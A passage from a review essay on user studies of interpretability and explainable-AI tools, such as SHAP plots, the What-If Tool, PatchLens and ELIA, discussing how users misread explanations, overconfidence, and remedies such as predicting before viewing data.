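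They wrote the answer options to test this idea. Each question had two correct options, two wrong ones that seemed plausible from a glance at the plot or from common beliefs about income, and one wrong one that did not. Random guessing would therefore give 40% correct answers, 40% plausible but wrong ones, and 20% that were simply wrong. The groups with tools scored between 40.9% and 44.2%. According to the published counts, 42% of their answers were correct, 43% were plausible but wrong, and 15% were simply wrong. These results fit people who hardly engaged with the questions almost as well as people who settled for a plausible answer. In either case, the tools gave their users very little help with these questions.

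The control group also had some explanations. Its hints included code and pictures that explained the model, and its members read more documentation and wrote more code than the other participants. The experiment therefore compares receiving explanations with having to ask for or produce them. The hints alone can't account for the control group's higher score, because the groups with interactive tools used just as many. The times are less reliable than the scores because the researchers found it hard to record how long people had explored the data before answering.

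The results from the interactive groups matter most for visual analytics, where designers often expect interaction to make people think harder. In this study, interaction added effort without improving accuracy. One user of the What-If Tool complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles", and some people used the interactive tools mainly to confirm what they already assumed. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), interactive explanations improved understanding or performance in some experiments but not in others. A tool with fewer controls might have done better in this study.

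### Feeling sure

In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident in their understanding of the plots answered more questions about them correctly (a correlation of 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). The survey scored how well people read the plots, while the experiment scored their conclusions about the data and the model. Confidence may therefore be a fair sign that someone has read a picture correctly, but a poor sign that they have drawn the right conclusion from it. The negative correlation may come partly from the control group, which was both less confident and more accurate than the others.

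People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding lower after having to apply it. Pictures that are easy to read may encourage the illusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood well what the easiest explanations showed but understood poorly what they left out. An attribution map is easy to read in the same way. It highlights a region but doesn't show what the network detected there or whether the answer would change if the region were removed.

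### Experts and novices

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which Kaur also co-wrote, bears on whether experience protects people from these mistakes. It compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Each explored data on Titanic passengers with SHAP plots of a model that predicted who survived, and could also write code. They then answered ten questions that tested how well they could interpret the model's outputs.

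Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The paper reports that novices performed better, but the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, as large as the difference. The experts were also not very senior, since all 23 participants were between 21 and 30 and the study classed them mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test.

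The two groups differed more clearly in their habits than in their scores. Novices studied each plot closely and treated SHAP as the truth about the model. Experts skimmed the plots, asked how SHAP calculated its values and often preferred to check an idea with their own code. This made them less likely to accept a false explanation, but it also led several to blame SHAP when the plots showed signs of problems in the data or the model. Only two experts correctly separated the tool from what it displayed. A developer who blames the tool in this way may overlook a real fault.

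The questions rewarded close reading, which suited the novices, but did not measure whether either group would notice a fault without help. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience made people a little less likely to choose the wrong answer that a plot suggested at a glance, but it did not stop them from settling for plausible answers in general.

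### Learners who can change the model

Changing a model and watching the result might teach people more than looking at plots. Lincroft and colleagues tested this with PatchLens, in which users move a language model's internal state from one sentence to another. Of 61 recruits with no formal background in AI, 32 followed a guided tutorial in PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool that shows how the parts of a small language model fit together. Everyone then answered 13 questions on topics such as how a model produces text one token at a time and why a confident answer can be wrong.

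PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so it can't establish that either tool taught people more, though it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not use. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91.

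The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 with PatchLens and 3.30 with Transformer Explainer, although the PatchLens group scored lower. This is weak evidence that PatchLens made people overconfident, because the difference in scores is uncertain and 15 people gave the same rating for every topic. Within each group, people with higher ratings tended to have higher scores.

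People's use of the tools differed much more. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer, partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. PatchLens users also borrowed questions from their tutorial. The tutorial used the text "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has only the information in its prompt. One participant tried the same test with a favourite kind of pet and also asked for their mother's name.

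These prompts are small experiments whose results could surprise the person who wrote them. But the study did not score the conclusions that people drew from these experiments, and its 13 questions covered language models in general. Participants also rated, before and after, whether they could explain why a model gave one response and not another. This rating rose for more people with PatchLens than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The participants never had to explain an actual response, so it is unknown whether the rise was justified.

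### Letting a language model explain the picture

A written explanation might help people who misread pictures. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web tool that adds such explanations automatically. ELIA analyses a language model with attribution maps, a projection that compares the user's prompt with known kinds of task, and a graph of features across layers. A second model, which can read images, receives each picture with a summary of its data and writes an explanation of what the picture shows.

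Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour. They rated the clarity, ease of use and plausibility of its pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% of the questions right, people with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped to close the gap between novices and experts. But no group used ELIA without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy enough for novices to score nearly as well as experts without them.

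The evidence about preference is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that users preferred interactive displays to static ones, but the pages they compared showed different analyses. The attribution heatmap, which users found hardest to use, was interactive.

A fluent explanation can seem plausible to its readers without being faithful to how the system works, a distinction that *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) repeats. ELIA tries to ensure faithfulness by splitting each explanation into claims and checking them against the data behind the picture. Across all its analyses, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. The attribution maps had the lowest pass rates, between 87% and 92%.

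This check catches misread numbers but not unsupported conclusions. One explanation included the claim that a full stop in the prompt "strongly guided" the placement of another in the output. The checker accepted this because the attribution scores were above a threshold, although the scores don't show that one full stop influenced the other. For claims without numbers, ELIA uses the model that wrote the explanation to judge it. That model approved a statement about what the early layers do because it matched a general principle about early layers, which is not evidence about the network being inspected. Eidt and Feldhus also found that switching off the features and paths ELIA had identified changed the network's output more than switching off random ones, which supports the graph but not every sentence written about it.

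### Asking for a prediction first

The best-tested remedy is to ask users what they expect before showing them the data. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge 16 relationships, such as the one between programmers' income and their free time. Half of the participants first drew the trend they expected. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was. Most plots had only nine points, and some of these suggested a false trend by chance.

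People who had made a prediction were right 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who had not. A smaller share of the relationships they reported were false (47.2%, compared with 53.5%), but that is still nearly half. In a second experiment, the researchers also highlighted evidence against people's expectations and showed how uncertain each sample was. Neither addition helped significantly, although Sarma and colleagues found that uncertainty displays reduced false discoveries in a different task.

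The experiment favours prediction because Koonchanok and colleagues chose the true relationships to match what 40 other people had believed, so a participant who trusted common sense over a noisy plot was usually right. A neural network can have important faults that nobody expects, as with the classifier that mistook a whale for a shark when a baseball was in the picture. A developer who gives more weight to their expectations might dismiss evidence of such a fault. Prediction would need a separate test on networks with both obvious and surprising faults.

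Making a prediction may help users more before they intervene on a network than before they look at a picture. If a user writes down that switching off a "dog" unit should hurt recognition of dogs but not of cats, the result can prove them wrong. None of these studies tested this.

### Guidance and warnings

Guided experiments have less direct support. PatchLens begins with worked examples and gives hints on request. Lincroft and colleagues based this design on research in which learners did worse when they explored simulations without guidance, but everyone who used PatchLens in their experiment had the guidance, so its effect is unknown. Their paper also describes a trial by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons with static versions and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of three topics, but scores on the topic of language models fell in every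 group, including the one without a lesson. Letting people experiment freely was evidently not enough for that topic.

Warnings have had mixed effects, and can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling correct results from wrong ones. In the experiment with tags on X-rays, a warning led people to reject the faulty model only when they also had scores for the right concept. Koonchanok and colleagues told all their participants that small samples could be noisy, but those who made no prediction still reported more false relationships than true ones. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies of lessons about chatbots. A two-hour workshop by Clerc and colleagues made people better at judging a chatbot's answers, but a short lesson by Puppart and Aru did not stop people from following wrong advice and made them ignore correct advice more often.

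Other remedies are still proposals. Naqvi and colleagues suggest prompts that remind novices to check a plot against the raw data, and guided routes that include searching for contradictions. They also suggest that experts and novices record their interpretations separately before comparing them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one corrects likely misreadings of the other.

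### Making users test what they believe

A tool could also require users to test a diagnosis with an experiment before they can record it. None of these studies tested such a rule. Users of the What-If Tool could edit the inputs and see the new prediction, but they still scored 41.7%, so making an intervention available is not enough. PatchLens centred its lessons on interventions, but it differed from Transformer Explainer in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate their effect.

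The control group's higher score in the 2024 experiment suggests that some effort helps, and Kaur and colleagues recommend designs that require a moderate amount. They also cite maze-solving experiments in which Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the pay and the difficulty of the explanations and found less over-reliance. Naqvi and colleagues conclude from recent work that a clear explanation can reduce over-reliance by making an answer easier to check. Effort and easier checking could both help if users put the effort into testing a belief rather than operating the tool.

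To find out, researchers could give two groups the same tool and the same mixture of faulty and sound networks, but require only one group to intervene. They would also have to judge whether each intervention could have contradicted the user's belief. The data scientist who tested the ages ran a check before deciding that all was good, but the altered data would pass that check.
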